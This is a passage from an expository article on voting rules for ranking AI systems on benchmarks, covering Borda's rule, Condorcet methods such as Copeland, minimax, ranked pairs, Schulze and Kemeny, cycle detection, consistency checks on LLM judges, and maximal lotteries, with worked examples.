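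With three systems, the axioms lead to Borda's rule in a few steps. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) reports Young's 1975 proof that any rule that satisfies reinforcement, treats all voters alike and treats all candidates alike must be a scoring rule, which gives a fixed number of points for each place. Let the points for first, second and third place be *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. On the two prompts above, A gets *s*₁ + *s*₃ and B gets 2*s*₂. Cancellation requires these totals to be equal, so the gap in points between first and second place must equal the gap between second and third. Faithfulness requires both gaps to be positive, and any points with equal, positive gaps give the same ranking as Borda's rule.

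*A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (Nitzan and Rubinstein, 1981) proves a version for full rankings, with monotonicity in place of faithfulness. It does not require each voter's comparisons to be transitive. This is useful with LLM judges, because a judge that compares answers two at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on a single prompt. Those preferences don't rank the three answers, but the evaluator can still count wins.

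### Improvement, unanimity and Condorcet winners

Monotonicity means that a system can't fall in the ranking because it did better. Under Borda's rule, a system that overtakes a rival on one prompt gains a point and the rival loses one, while all other scores stay the same. Improving a system's answers therefore never lowers its rank.

Borda's rule also satisfies the Pareto condition. If B ranks above C on every prompt, B gets at least one more point than C on each. This is why B leads C by exactly five points in Example 1.

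A Condorcet winner never finishes last under Borda's rule, because all its margins are positive and its score is therefore above average. Likewise, a system that loses to every other has a below-average score and never finishes first. Goto and Nakada cite a 2019 result by Okamoto and Sakai that Borda's is the only scoring rule that never ranks such a system first. A leaderboard that counts first places can do so if the system's rivals split the remaining first places.

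A guarantee of finishing above average is weak when there are many systems. Suppose 21 systems compete on 101 prompts. One system comes first on 51 prompts and last on the other 50, while the other 20 always finish in the same order. The erratic system beats every rival by 51 to 50 and has a majority of the first places, but Borda's rule ranks it eleventh. A buyer who needs consistent answers might accept that ranking, but one who wants the best answer as often as possible would not.

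### Letting the strength of preferences count

Maskin illustrates his objection to IIA with the same pattern as Example 1, with 55% of voters in the larger group and 45% in the smaller. His replacement, "modified IIA", allows the order of two candidates to depend on which of them each voter prefers and how many other candidates the voter places between them. *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests calling it "middle IIA".

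In Example 1, three prompts put A one place above B, and two put B two places above A. Under Borda's rule, these gaps add up to three places in A's favour and four in B's. When C moves to last place on every prompt, it no longer separates B from A on the two prompts that favour B, so the total gap in B's favour shrinks from four places to two. Because this gap changes, modified IIA permits the order of A and B to change.

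Although weaker than IIA, modified IIA still excludes some familiar rules, including plurality rule, which ranks candidates by their number of first places. Maskin imagines a Republican primary in which 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. Trump wins under plurality rule, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio from first to last, Kasich would win. Rubio is not between Kasich and Trump on those ballots before or after the change, so under modified IIA the move should not affect their order. Leaderboards that count how many tasks each system wins have the same problem, since two similar systems can split the first places.

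Maskin proves that Borda's is the only continuous rule that satisfies modified IIA and five other conditions. The rule must:

- work for every profile
- treat all voters alike
- treat all candidates alike
- respond positively when a candidate moves up
- satisfy "ranking consistency", a weak form of reinforcement

Ranking consistency applies only when several groups produce exactly the same strict ranking. It requires the top candidate in that ranking to stay on top when the groups merge. The theorem fails without this condition, because Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that satisfy modified IIA and the other usual requirements but differ from Borda's.

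Example 2 shows the main idea of Maskin's proof. If its three rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) appeared three times each, instead of four, three and two times, the three systems would be in symmetrical positions. A rule that put A above B would then also have to put B above C and C above A, which is a cycle and not a ranking. Putting B above A would produce the reverse cycle. So A and B would have to tie.

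In that imaginary profile, six prompts put A one place above B and three put B two places above A. The same is true in Example 2, where the six prompts are a group of four and a group of two. Modified IIA and equal treatment of prompts therefore require A and B to tie in Example 2 as well, as they do under Borda's rule.

The theorem covers strict rankings by a continuum of voters, an idealization of a very large electorate. Maskin leaves open how far it extends to a finite number of voters. His case for using Borda's rule on a benchmark therefore depends less on the theorem than on his claim that positions in a ranking are evidence of how strong voters' preferences are.

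### Does this defence suit evaluation data?

Maskin derives that evidence from an assumption called exchangeability. Before an observer sees a voter's ranking, any assignment of the voter's levels of satisfaction to the candidates must be as likely as any other. Suppose the three levels are 90, 70 and 60, and the voter prefers A to B. If C is between them, A has 90 and B has 60, a gap of 30. If C is below both, A has 90 and B has 70, a gap of 20. If C is above both, A has 70 and B has 60, a gap of 10. The gap is largest with C in the middle for any three different levels, so it is also larger on average.

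Exchangeability is reasonable if the evaluator chooses the rule before knowing which systems will enter. It is much less reasonable once the evaluator knows that some entries are versions of the same system. B and C might be such versions in Example 1, where they are ranked next to each other on every prompt.

Even without near-copies, rank can be a poor measure of quality. If twenty systems score between 80% and 82% on one task, a gain of two points may lift a system past all of them and earn it twenty wins. On a task where scores are spread widely, a gain of ten points might earn it only one or two. Under Borda's rule, if system A ranks two places above system B on one prompt and B ranks one place above A on two others, these leads cancel out. Maskin points out that his axioms together imply such trade-offs between voters, although none of them is explicitly about trade-offs.

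He infers strength of preference from positions in a ranking because he knows of no reliable way to measure it directly. An experimenter can offer someone X and Y to see which they prefer, but no similar test shows by how much. Evaluators can often see the gaps between systems directly, because many benchmarks record scores on a common scale.

The argument also doesn't apply to a site like Arena, where a visitor sees only two answers and can't place anything between them. The argument works best when a grader ranks a varied set of answers to each prompt, the list of systems is stable, and scores are missing or hard to compare.

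### Benchmarks that use these rules

MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison, uses Borda's rule. *MMTEB* (2025), which describes its multilingual extension, treats each task as a voter. It justifies this choice by citing earlier research that found the method more robust for comparing language-processing systems. It also reports average scores, so readers can see when the two methods give different results. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) notes that tasks on such leaderboards use different metrics and that the rankings depend critically on how evaluators combine those metrics.

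HELM has used mean win rate for a similar reason. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) combines exact-match accuracy on some tests with other measures, including a word-overlap score for translation. Liang, Mai and colleagues considered averaging the results, which would have been easier to understand, but thought it dubious to average different metrics. They chose mean win rate because it makes sense even when the units differ. They acknowledged that the number can't be interpreted on its own, because it depends on which models are compared.

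More recent HELM leaderboards do not all use mean win rate. *HELM Arabic* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, which develops HELM, compares models by their mean score on seven benchmarks. The best model with openly available weights scored 0.786, and adding other models will not change that score. HELM as a whole entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to the project's documentation.

Borda-style scores also appear on leaderboards where people judge the answers. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, created one called *HUMAINE*, with 27 models. Its main score is the expected number of points a model would earn from playing each of the other 26 once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Prolific calculates the expected points from a model related to Bradley-Terry instead of counting them directly, and adjusts them to represent the target population.

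## Checking whether the majority comparisons form a ranking

Condorcet rules avoid the reversal in Example 1, where the presence of C put B ahead of A. They differ mainly in how they handle cycles, so an evaluator who finds no cycle rarely has to choose between them. Checking for cycles takes little computation even on a large leaderboard, since 100 systems have only 4,950 pairs.

### How to run the check

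1. For each pair of systems, record which one won more of their comparisons, or that they tied.
2. Count how many rivals each system beats. With *m* systems and no ties, the majority relation is a ranking exactly when these counts are *m* − 1, *m* − 2 and so on down to 0.
3. If it isn't a ranking, look for a system that beats all *m* − 1 rivals. This is the Condorcet winner.
4. If there is no such system, find the Smith set, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it.

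In Example 1, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the ranking is A, B, C. In Example 2, each system beats one rival and the Smith set contains all three, so the check doesn't narrow the choice.

If a system D is added to Example 2 and comes last on all nine prompts, A, B and C each beat two rivals and D beats none, so D is outside the Smith set. If D instead comes first on all nine prompts, it is the Condorcet winner. The cycle then affects only the places below D, and a buyer who needs just one system can ignore it.

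To find the Smith set on a longer list, start with the system that beats the most rivals, which is always in the set. Add every system it fails to beat, then every system that any new member fails to beat, and repeat until there are none left to add.

Ties make step 2 unreliable. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) point out in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* that A can tie with B and B with C while A and C do not tie. These results contain no cycle but still don't form a ranking, so when there are ties, the evaluator has to test each triple for transitivity.

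### Three conditions that rule out cycles

Gordienko and colleagues recommend much the same check, but they first test the voters' rankings for three patterns, each of which guarantees a transitive result. An evaluator with finished results could skip the pattern test, because the direct check is simpler. The patterns are useful because if a profile has one of them, no reweighting or removal of voters can create a cycle. By contrast, if the three groups in Example 2 had five, two and two prompts, the majority relation would be the ranking A, B, C and the direct check would pass, but moving one prompt from the first group to the second would bring the cycle back.

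In a single-peaked profile, all the voters' preferences fall away from their favourites along the same line of systems. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU's questions on human aging:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106-Preview | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Time | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106-Preview |
| Length | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-1106-Preview |

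The line runs from GPT-4-1106-Preview through GPT-4-0613 to GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each metric ranks a different model first, but GPT-4-0613 beats both of the others 2–1, and GPT-3.5-Turbo beats GPT-4-1106-Preview 2–1.

To see why this always works, suppose the voters are lined up by the position of their favourites, and let M be the middle voter's favourite. Any system to the left of M loses to it, because the middle voter and everyone further right prefer M, and they are a majority. The same argument applies to systems on the right, so M is a Condorcet winner. Preferences over the remaining systems are still single-peaked, so repeating the argument gives second place, third place and so on. With three systems, single-peakedness means that at least one of them never comes last. Example 2 fails this condition because each system comes last for some voter.

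A profile is group-separable if every set of three or more systems can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks one group entirely above the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better. Suppose A is a large model and B and C are small, fast ones. One accuracy metric ranks them A, B, C, another ranks them A, C, B, and a speed metric ranks them B, C, A. Every system comes last once, so the profile is not single-peaked, but every metric puts A entirely above or entirely below the other two. A therefore has the same result against B as against C, winning both comparisons 2–1. B beats C in a separate comparison, also by 2–1, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. With more systems, the evaluator keeps splitting the groups in the same way.

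The third pattern is near-consensus, where any two voters disagree about at most one pair of systems. For example, if some voters rank A, B, C and the rest rank A, C, B, they disagree only about B and C. All the disagreements in such a profile must concern the same pair. If one voter swapped B and C in a shared ranking and another swapped D and E, those two voters would disagree about both pairs.

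Single-peakedness and group separability guarantee a transitive result only when the number of voters is odd. Example 1 has both patterns, since B never comes last and every prompt puts A either above or below both other systems. If we keep one prompt of each kind, A > B > C and B > C > A, then A ties with B and with C, but B beats C on both prompts, so the ties are not transitive. An odd number of voters with strict rankings can't tie on any pair. Near-consensus doesn't need an odd number, because a tie between the two disputed systems gives them the same place in the ranking.

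### How often real results form a ranking

For HELM's MMLU results, Gordienko and colleagues found that the majority relation was transitive in 93.65% of profiles, yet 51 of the 57 subjects had at least one cycle. Both can be true because there are about 30,000 ways to choose three of the 22 models and three of the six metrics, so even a subject with few cycles is likely to have one somewhere.

The two tests also used different metrics. The transitivity test combined 83 sets of three to nine models with every set of three to six metrics from a list of six. Four of those six were closely related measures of accuracy, and the other two were response time and response length. The search for cycles used six metrics, only one of which was plain accuracy.

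With three accuracy metrics, the majority relation was transitive in every profile. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, it was transitive in 99.94% of profiles. The two accuracy metrics usually agree and form a majority, so the result is close to a ranking by accuracy alone. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the share fell to 80.84%. If three metrics ranked the same sets of models at random, the majority relation would be transitive about 82% of the time. Real metrics therefore produce fewer cycles than random rankings mainly when several of them measure the same thing.

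The number of systems also matters, because each extra system adds triples that could form a cycle:

| Models and metrics | Transitive on HELM MMLU | Transitive for random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models, 3 metrics | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 models, 3 metrics | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 models, 3 metrics | 80.0% | 14.2% |
| 9 models, 4 metrics | 58.5% | 0.03% |

The drop in the last row is probably due to ties, since four metrics can split 2–2.

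Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, on 80 machine-learning datasets from the OpenML collection. The voters were accuracy, training time and the time needed to process test data. The majority relation gave a full ranking on 40 datasets and a Condorcet winner without a full ranking on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the Smith set left out at least one classifier. Only four datasets had any of the three patterns, so a profile without them may still give a full ranking.

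Cycles were rarer on PMLB, another collection of datasets, where the metrics were accuracy and two measures of robustness. Of its 63 datasets, 51 gave a full ranking of six classifiers and 60 had a Condorcet winner.

### Telling a real cycle from chance

Small samples can produce a cycle even when the systems are equally good. Suppose each of the three results between A, B and C is an independent coin flip. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, one in each direction, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. One quarter is the right baseline for a site like Arena, where different visitors judge each pair, or for an LLM judge that answers at random when it can't tell two systems apart.

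Voters who rank all three systems produce fewer chance cycles, because their comparisons are linked. There are three rankings with A above B, and only one of them also has B above C. A voter with a random ranking who prefers A to B is therefore more likely to put C above B than below it, whereas a cycle needs majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. The chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, or 5.6%, with three such voters. As the number of voters grows, it approaches

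1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

The evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its closest comparison. In Example 2, C beats A by five prompts to four, the closest result nine prompts can give. If one of C's five wins had gone to A, the cycle would have disappeared. With 900 prompts in the same proportions, C would win by 500 to 400. Two equal systems would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries, so the cycle would be hard to attribute to chance. Searching a whole leaderboard for cycles requires stronger evidence, because 20 systems contain 1,140 triples and a few will look convincing by chance.

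Resampling tests all the margins at once. The evaluator draws nine prompts at random, with replacement, from the nine in Example 2, recomputes the majority relation, and repeats this many times. The cycle reappears in about 46% of the samples, and about 37% give the ranking A, B, C. Nine prompts are therefore too few to tell whether these systems form a cycle.

A transitive result can also change when the test questions are resampled. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the MMLU questions for 3,825 profiles in which accuracy, time and length had produced a ranking. On average, the original Condorcet winner still beat every rival in 87.1% of samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

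### Counting circular triads

In 1940, Kendall and Babington Smith proposed a way to measure how far one judge's comparisons are from forming a ranking. They counted circular triads, meaning sets of three items that form a cycle. There is no need to inspect each triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others, and in a cycle none does. If item *i* beats *wᵢ* others and there are no ties, it is the top item in *wᵢ*(*wᵢ* − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the number of circular triads:

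*T* = *m*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/6 − Σ *wᵢ*(*wᵢ* − 1)/2

For five systems with 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, this gives 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1. The three systems with 2 wins form a cycle.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses this count to check LLM judges. The largest possible number of circular triads is (*m*³ − *m*)/24 when *m* is odd and (*m*³ − 4*m*)/24 when *m* is even. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by this maximum, so a judge with one circular triad out of a possible five, when comparing five systems, scores 0.8. The coefficient overstates consistency when a judge compares only a few items. A judge who flips coins averages 0.75 with three items, 0.5 with five and 0.3 with eight, and approaches zero only on long lists.

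Pokharel and colleagues asked three small language models which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. With hundreds of cases on each list, the models scored between about 0.79 and 0.93 for consistency, meaning roughly 2% to 5% of triples were circular. Consistency within one set of comparisons did not guarantee a stable ranking. One model, Qwen, was the least consistent on three of the four datasets, but on all four its rankings changed least between independent samples of pairs.

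Stronger judges seem to produce fewer cycles, and much of the inconsistency disappears when evaluators combine many prompts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older judges on answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three systems were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate when the systems were close in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Answer order affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions.

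Xu and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results. When they also averaged over all the instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 systems contained no cycle. On some instructions, though, its preferences were intransitive even when switching the order changed none of them, so order was not the only cause of intransitivity.

A low average rate of circular triples can hide inputs where they are common. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four language models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular triple. Each document has 56 triples, so even a low rate can affect many documents. Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest rate, and its cycles affected about as many documents as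 they would have if scattered at random. Mistral-Small's cycles were more concentrated, and on its worst document 17 of the 56 triples were circular, slightly more than coin flips would produce on average. An evaluator could send such documents to human judges.

An absence of cycles is weak evidence that a judge is right. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, fitted a statistical model that estimates the reliability of eight LLM judges without human scores. Judges with fewer cycles received higher estimates, and those with higher estimates tended to agree better with people. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Qian and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't detect a bias that most of the judges share.

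A careful judge can also produce a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model may switch between several consistent orderings when it answers the same kind of question repeatedly. Pooling its answers can then produce a cycle, as pooling the three groups of prompts did in Example 2. Collecting more answers would make such a cycle clearer instead of removing it, so before treating the cycle as noise, the evaluator should look for what determines which ordering the model uses, such as the wording of the instructions.

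## Resolving cycles: Condorcet rankings, shortlists and lotteries

If a cycle is too clear to be explained by chance, the evaluator has to decide what to publish. Any ranking of the systems in Example 2 contradicts at least one of the three majorities, and Condorcet rules differ mainly in which majority they overrule. The evaluator can also publish a shortlist or a set of probabilities instead of a ranking.

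Some benchmarks can't produce cycles. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats each question as a voter that ranks models by how many of their repeated attempts at it succeed. With only one attempt per question, a voter can only separate the models that solved the question from those that didn't. A's margin over B is the number of questions A solved minus the number B solved, so the majority relation follows accuracy and can't contain a cycle. Cycles become possible when a voter can place systems on three or more levels.

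### Five rules applied to Example 2

In Example 2, A beats B by 3, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 1.

**Copeland's rule** gives a system one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. A, B and C get one point each, so they tie. Rofin and colleagues use wins minus losses, which always gives the same order. Copeland's rule uses only the majority relation, and in a cycle of three, each system beats one rival and loses to the other. No rule that uses only this information and treats the systems alike could separate them.

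**Minimax** ranks systems by their worst defeat, smallest first. A's worst defeat is by 1, B's is by 3 and C's is by 5, so the ranking is A, B, C.

**Ranked pairs**, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the victories from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle:

1. B beats C by 5. Keep it.
2. A beats B by 3. Keep it.
3. C beats A by 1. This would complete the cycle, so drop it.

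The two remaining victories give the order A, B, C.

**Schulze's rule** also counts indirect victories. If A beats B and B beats C, these victories form a chain from A to C, which is as strong as its weakest victory. One system ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back.

| Pair | Strongest chain forward | Strongest chain back |
|---|---|---|
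| A and B | A–B: 3 | B–C–A: 1 |
| A and C | A–B–C: 3 | C–A: 1 |
| B and C | B–C: 5 | C–A–B: 1 |

The order is again A, B, C. A ranks above C although C beat A directly, because A's chain through B is stronger.

**Kemeny's rule** scores each possible ranking by the number of pairwise comparisons it agrees with, and chooses the ranking with the highest score. With three pairs compared on each of nine prompts, there are 27 comparisons.

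| Ranking | Agreement on A and B | Agreement on A and C | Agreement on B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 4 | 7 | 17 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Borda's rule ties A and B at 10 wins each, with C on 7. B's large win over C makes up for its loss to A.

Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all overrule the 5–4 majority for C over A, which is the closest of the three results. Measuring victories by winning votes instead of margins would not change this, since 7, 6 and 5 votes come in the same order as margins of 5, 3 and 1. The four rules always choose the same winner when there are three systems and no equal margins, but they can disagree when there are four or more systems.

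### Which guarantees each rule offers

The table compares the five rules with Borda's. A rule passes the Smith set test if every system in the Smith set finishes above every system outside it. Clone independence means adding or removing a clone doesn't change which of the other systems can win. Participation means adding a voter never changes the winner to a system that voter ranks lower. The running times are for *m* systems and exclude building the comparison table.

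| Rule | Condorcet winner first | Smith set first | Clone independence | Monotonicity | Reinforcement | Participation | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | about *m*² steps |
| Minimax | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | about *m*² steps |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | about *m*³ steps |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | about *m*³ steps |
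| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | For whole rankings only | No | NP-hard |
| Borda | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | about *m*² steps |

Minimax can pick a winner outside the Smith set, even one that loses to every other system. Suppose the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each occur on three of nine prompts, so that every system in the cycle loses to one other by 6 to 3. Now add a system D that comes first on four of the prompts and last on the other five. D loses to A, B and C, but only by 5 to 4 each time. Minimax ranks D first because its worst defeat is the smallest, a result an evaluator would find hard to explain.

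Ranked pairs and Schulze look like the safest choices for a leaderboard where developers submit many versions of the same system. However, they are harder to explain than a count of wins, and a result between two other systems can change the order of A and B by completing a chain or blocking a pair.

Copeland's rule doesn't have that problem. Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1980 that if no majorities are tied, counting wins is the only way to rank systems from the majority relation that meets three conditions. The method must treat all systems alike. If A is level with B or above it, another win for A must leave A strictly above B. And the order of A and B must not depend on contests that involve neither of them. The third condition is weaker than IIA because it still lets A's result against C affect the order of A and B. However, Copeland's rule counts a win over the strongest rival exactly as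 much as a win over the weakest.

Kemeny's rule has its own characterization. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that it is the only rule that treats all systems alike and meets two further conditions:

- If two sets of prompts have a best ranking in common, the best rankings for the combined set are exactly the ones they share.
- No system may stand directly below one that it beats. If two neighbours tie, swapping them must give an equally good ranking.

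In Example 2, the condition on neighbours leaves the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, which follow the cycle from different starting points. Reinforcement leads to a rule that adds up the points each voter gives to whole rankings. Swapping two neighbours changes a ranking's agreement with the voters only on that pair. For the swap to raise the total exactly when a majority favours it, every voter's view of the pair must carry the same weight, so the total becomes a count of agreements.

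Kemeny's rule still violates reinforcement for single pairs, as every Condorcet rule does. Adding six balanced prompts to Example 1 changed Kemeny's ranking from A, B, C to B, A, C. This doesn't violate reinforcement for entire rankings, because A, B, C was not among the best rankings for the six added prompts. That guarantee rarely helps in practice, because a coding leaderboard and a mathematics leaderboard with 20 systems each will seldom agree on an entire ranking.

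### When an extra voter backfires

No rule in the table satisfies both the Condorcet condition and participation. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that none can, if the rule always names a single winner and there are at least four systems and 25 voters. His proof starts with 15 voters and then adds four more:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | D | C | B |
| 3 | A | D | B | C |
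| 5 | D | B | C | A |
| 4 | B | C | A | D |
| 4 added later | C | A | B | D |

Suppose a Condorcet rule did satisfy participation. If X's worst defeat is by *k* votes and X beats Y by more than *k*, then Y can't win.

Suppose Y did win, and *k* + 1 more voters then join who rank Y first and X second. Y must still win, because otherwise one of these voters would have done better to stay away. But X gains *k* + 1 votes on every rival except Y, which is enough to reverse all its defeats. X also still beats Y, because its lead over Y was at least *k* + 2, given that strict rankings make the margins either all odd or all even. X is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the rule must choose X instead of Y.

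Among the first 15 voters, A's worst defeat is by 3 and A beats D by 5, so D can't win. D's worst defeat is by 5 and D beats both B and C by 7, so B and C can't win either, and the rule must choose A.

After the four extra voters join, B's worst defeat is by 3 and B beats C by 5, so C cannot win. C's worst defeat is by 5 and C beats A by 7, so A cannot win either. The winner must now be B or D, and all four new voters prefer A to both. At least one of them would have got a better result by not voting, so the rule violates participation.

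Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all move first place from A to B in this example. Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters later used a computer search to show that 12 voters are enough for the theorem to hold.

This result is awkward for a benchmark, even though prompts have no interests to harm. Adding four prompts on which A beats B would put B in first place. This can't happen under Borda's rule, because each of those prompts gives A more points than B. It can't happen under Condorcet rules either if there is a Condorcet winner both before and after the prompts are added, so the risk is limited to leaderboards with a cycle near the top.

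### Computing Kemeny's ranking, or something close to it

Checking every ranking works only for short lists. Ten systems have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and 20 have more than two quintillion. Finding the ranking that Kemeny's rule picks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Rofin and colleagues left the rule out of their study for this reason. Real leaderboards are often easier than the worst case. If every system in one group beats every system in another, Kemeny's rule ranks the whole first group higher. The evaluator can then order each group separately, and only the groups that contain cycles are hard to order.

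Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate Kemeny's ranking by giving each system *a* a rating θₐ within a fixed range and adjusting the ratings to reduce

*L* = Σ *N*(*a*, *b*) / (1 + exp((θₐ − θ_b)/τ)),

where *N*(*a*, *b*) is the number of voters who rank *a* above *b*, and the sum covers all ordered pairs. If *a*'s rating is far above *b*'s, the fraction is close to zero. If it is far below, the fraction is close to one, and *L* counts almost one error for each voter who preferred *a*. The constant τ sets how sharp the change is. With a small τ, minimizing *L* is nearly the same as minimizing disagreements, which is Kemeny's aim, but a computer can now improve the ratings in small steps.

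If there is a Condorcet winner, the ratings that minimize *L* put it at the top of the range. For a system *c* and a rival *b*, the two terms of *L* add up to *N*(*c*, *b*) minus the product of *c*'s margin over *b* and a quantity that grows with *c*'s rating. A Condorcet winner's margins are all positive, so raising its rating always reduces *L*. However, *L* can have several local minima, and the usual step-by-step search may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

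Lanctot and colleagues tested the search on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of data from elections, sport and other sources, and grouped the sets by number of options. When there was a Condorcet winner, the search put it first at least 92% of the time in every group with up to 500 options, but only 56% of the time beyond 500. On the 865 sets small enough to compute Kemeny's ranking exactly, the approximation reversed at most 4.3% of pairs on average in any group. An evaluator can find a Condorcet winner by counting, so publishing a ranking from this method without checking its first place would be careless.

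On a relabelled version of Example 1, the new method put the Condorcet winner first, while Elo, the chess rating system that fits much the same model as Bradley-Terry, put the Borda winner first. A variant of the new method, which uses a different formula that is easier to minimize, also put the Borda winner first.

The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, among 52,958 people. In each of 50 trials, the researchers built a ranking from 28,049 games and used it to predict the order of finish in the other 3,000. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so guessing would get 10.5 wrong on average. Elo and Copeland's rule both got 8.34 wrong, the new method 8.10 and its variant 8.05. The gains are modest and perhaps slightly overstated, because the error on the test games rose again after these low points, and a user wouldn't know when to stop. In a simulation with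 20 players, the new method and its variant came closest to the true order when at least 59% of pairs had never met.

### What the rules change on real benchmarks

Rofin and colleagues compared Copeland, minimax and several scoring rules on public leaderboards. On GLUE, a system called ERNIE beat all 29 other entries, so every Condorcet rule ranked it first, as did the average score. SuperGLUE, a harder successor with 22 entries, had no Condorcet winner, and whether ERNIE ranked above the human baseline depended on the voting rule. The average score and Borda's rule put ERNIE first, Copeland's rule put the human baseline first, and minimax tied the two.

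Minimax left 21 of GLUE's 30 entries tied with another entry, compared with six under Copeland's rule and none under Borda's. We should expect many ties under minimax with about ten tasks, because an entry's worst defeat can take only a few different values. Minimax can pick a winner from such data, but it is a poor way to produce a full ranking.

Rofin and colleagues took two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how many times an addition changed the order of the first two. On GLUE, this happened about 8 times per run under Borda's rule and about 3 times under both Copeland and minimax. So the two Condorcet rules violate IIA in practice as well as in theory, but less often than Borda's rule does.

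Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found that the choice of rule often matters little. They ranked eight programs by their scores on 54 Atari games, treating each game as a voter. No two games gave the same ranking, yet all nine voting rules put Rainbow first. Only A3C changed its place relative to the others, ranking second by number of first places and fifth under Borda's rule. They also ranked 25 language models on the eight tasks of AgentBench. GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner and came first under every rule.

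The rules disagreed more when the list was longer and the systems were similar. The same researchers ranked 150 versions of a game-playing agent on 46 tasks, after 13 attempts at each task. One version beat 148 of the other 149 and tied with the remaining one. Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze put it first, while Borda's rule, in which narrow wins add little to the score, put it seventh.

These studies show how rankings differ, but they can't show which ranking is right. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules with human opinion. Six language models ranked all six models' answers to each question, and the researchers measured how well each rule's combined ranking correlated with the models' order on Chatbot Arena. On the general question set, Kemeny's rule had the highest average correlation, at 0.37, compared with 0.34 for Copeland, 0.30 for Borda and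 0.31 for the best single judge. But on a second measure of correlation, Borda beat Copeland, and Kemeny came second to another rule. Under every rule, results also varied far more between questions than the averages did between rules. Arena's overall order is a rough standard for a single question, since the weakest model may well give the best answer to it. The study gives some reason to combine several judges, but very little reason to prefer Kemeny's rule to Borda's.

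The choice of weights may matter more than the choice of rule. Rofin and colleagues checked, for each system on SuperGLUE, whether any set of task weights would let it beat or tie every other system. Such weights existed for 10 of the 22 entries, so an evaluator who sets the weights after seeing the results can make any of those 10 a winner. The language model T5, for instance, could win if all the weight were split equally between two question-answering datasets.

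### Giving each system a probability

An evaluator can also resolve a cycle with a lottery, which gives each system a probability instead of a rank. A maximal lottery is one that no other system beats on average. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of drawing A, B and C in Example 2. The expected margins of a system drawn from this lottery are:

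- against A: −3*b* + *c*
- against B: 3*a* − 5*c*
- against C: −*a* + 5*b*

None of these may be negative. All three are zero when *c* = 3*b* and *a* = 5*b*. The probabilities must add up to one, so A gets 5/9, B gets 1/9 and C gets 3/9. In any cycle of three, each system's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

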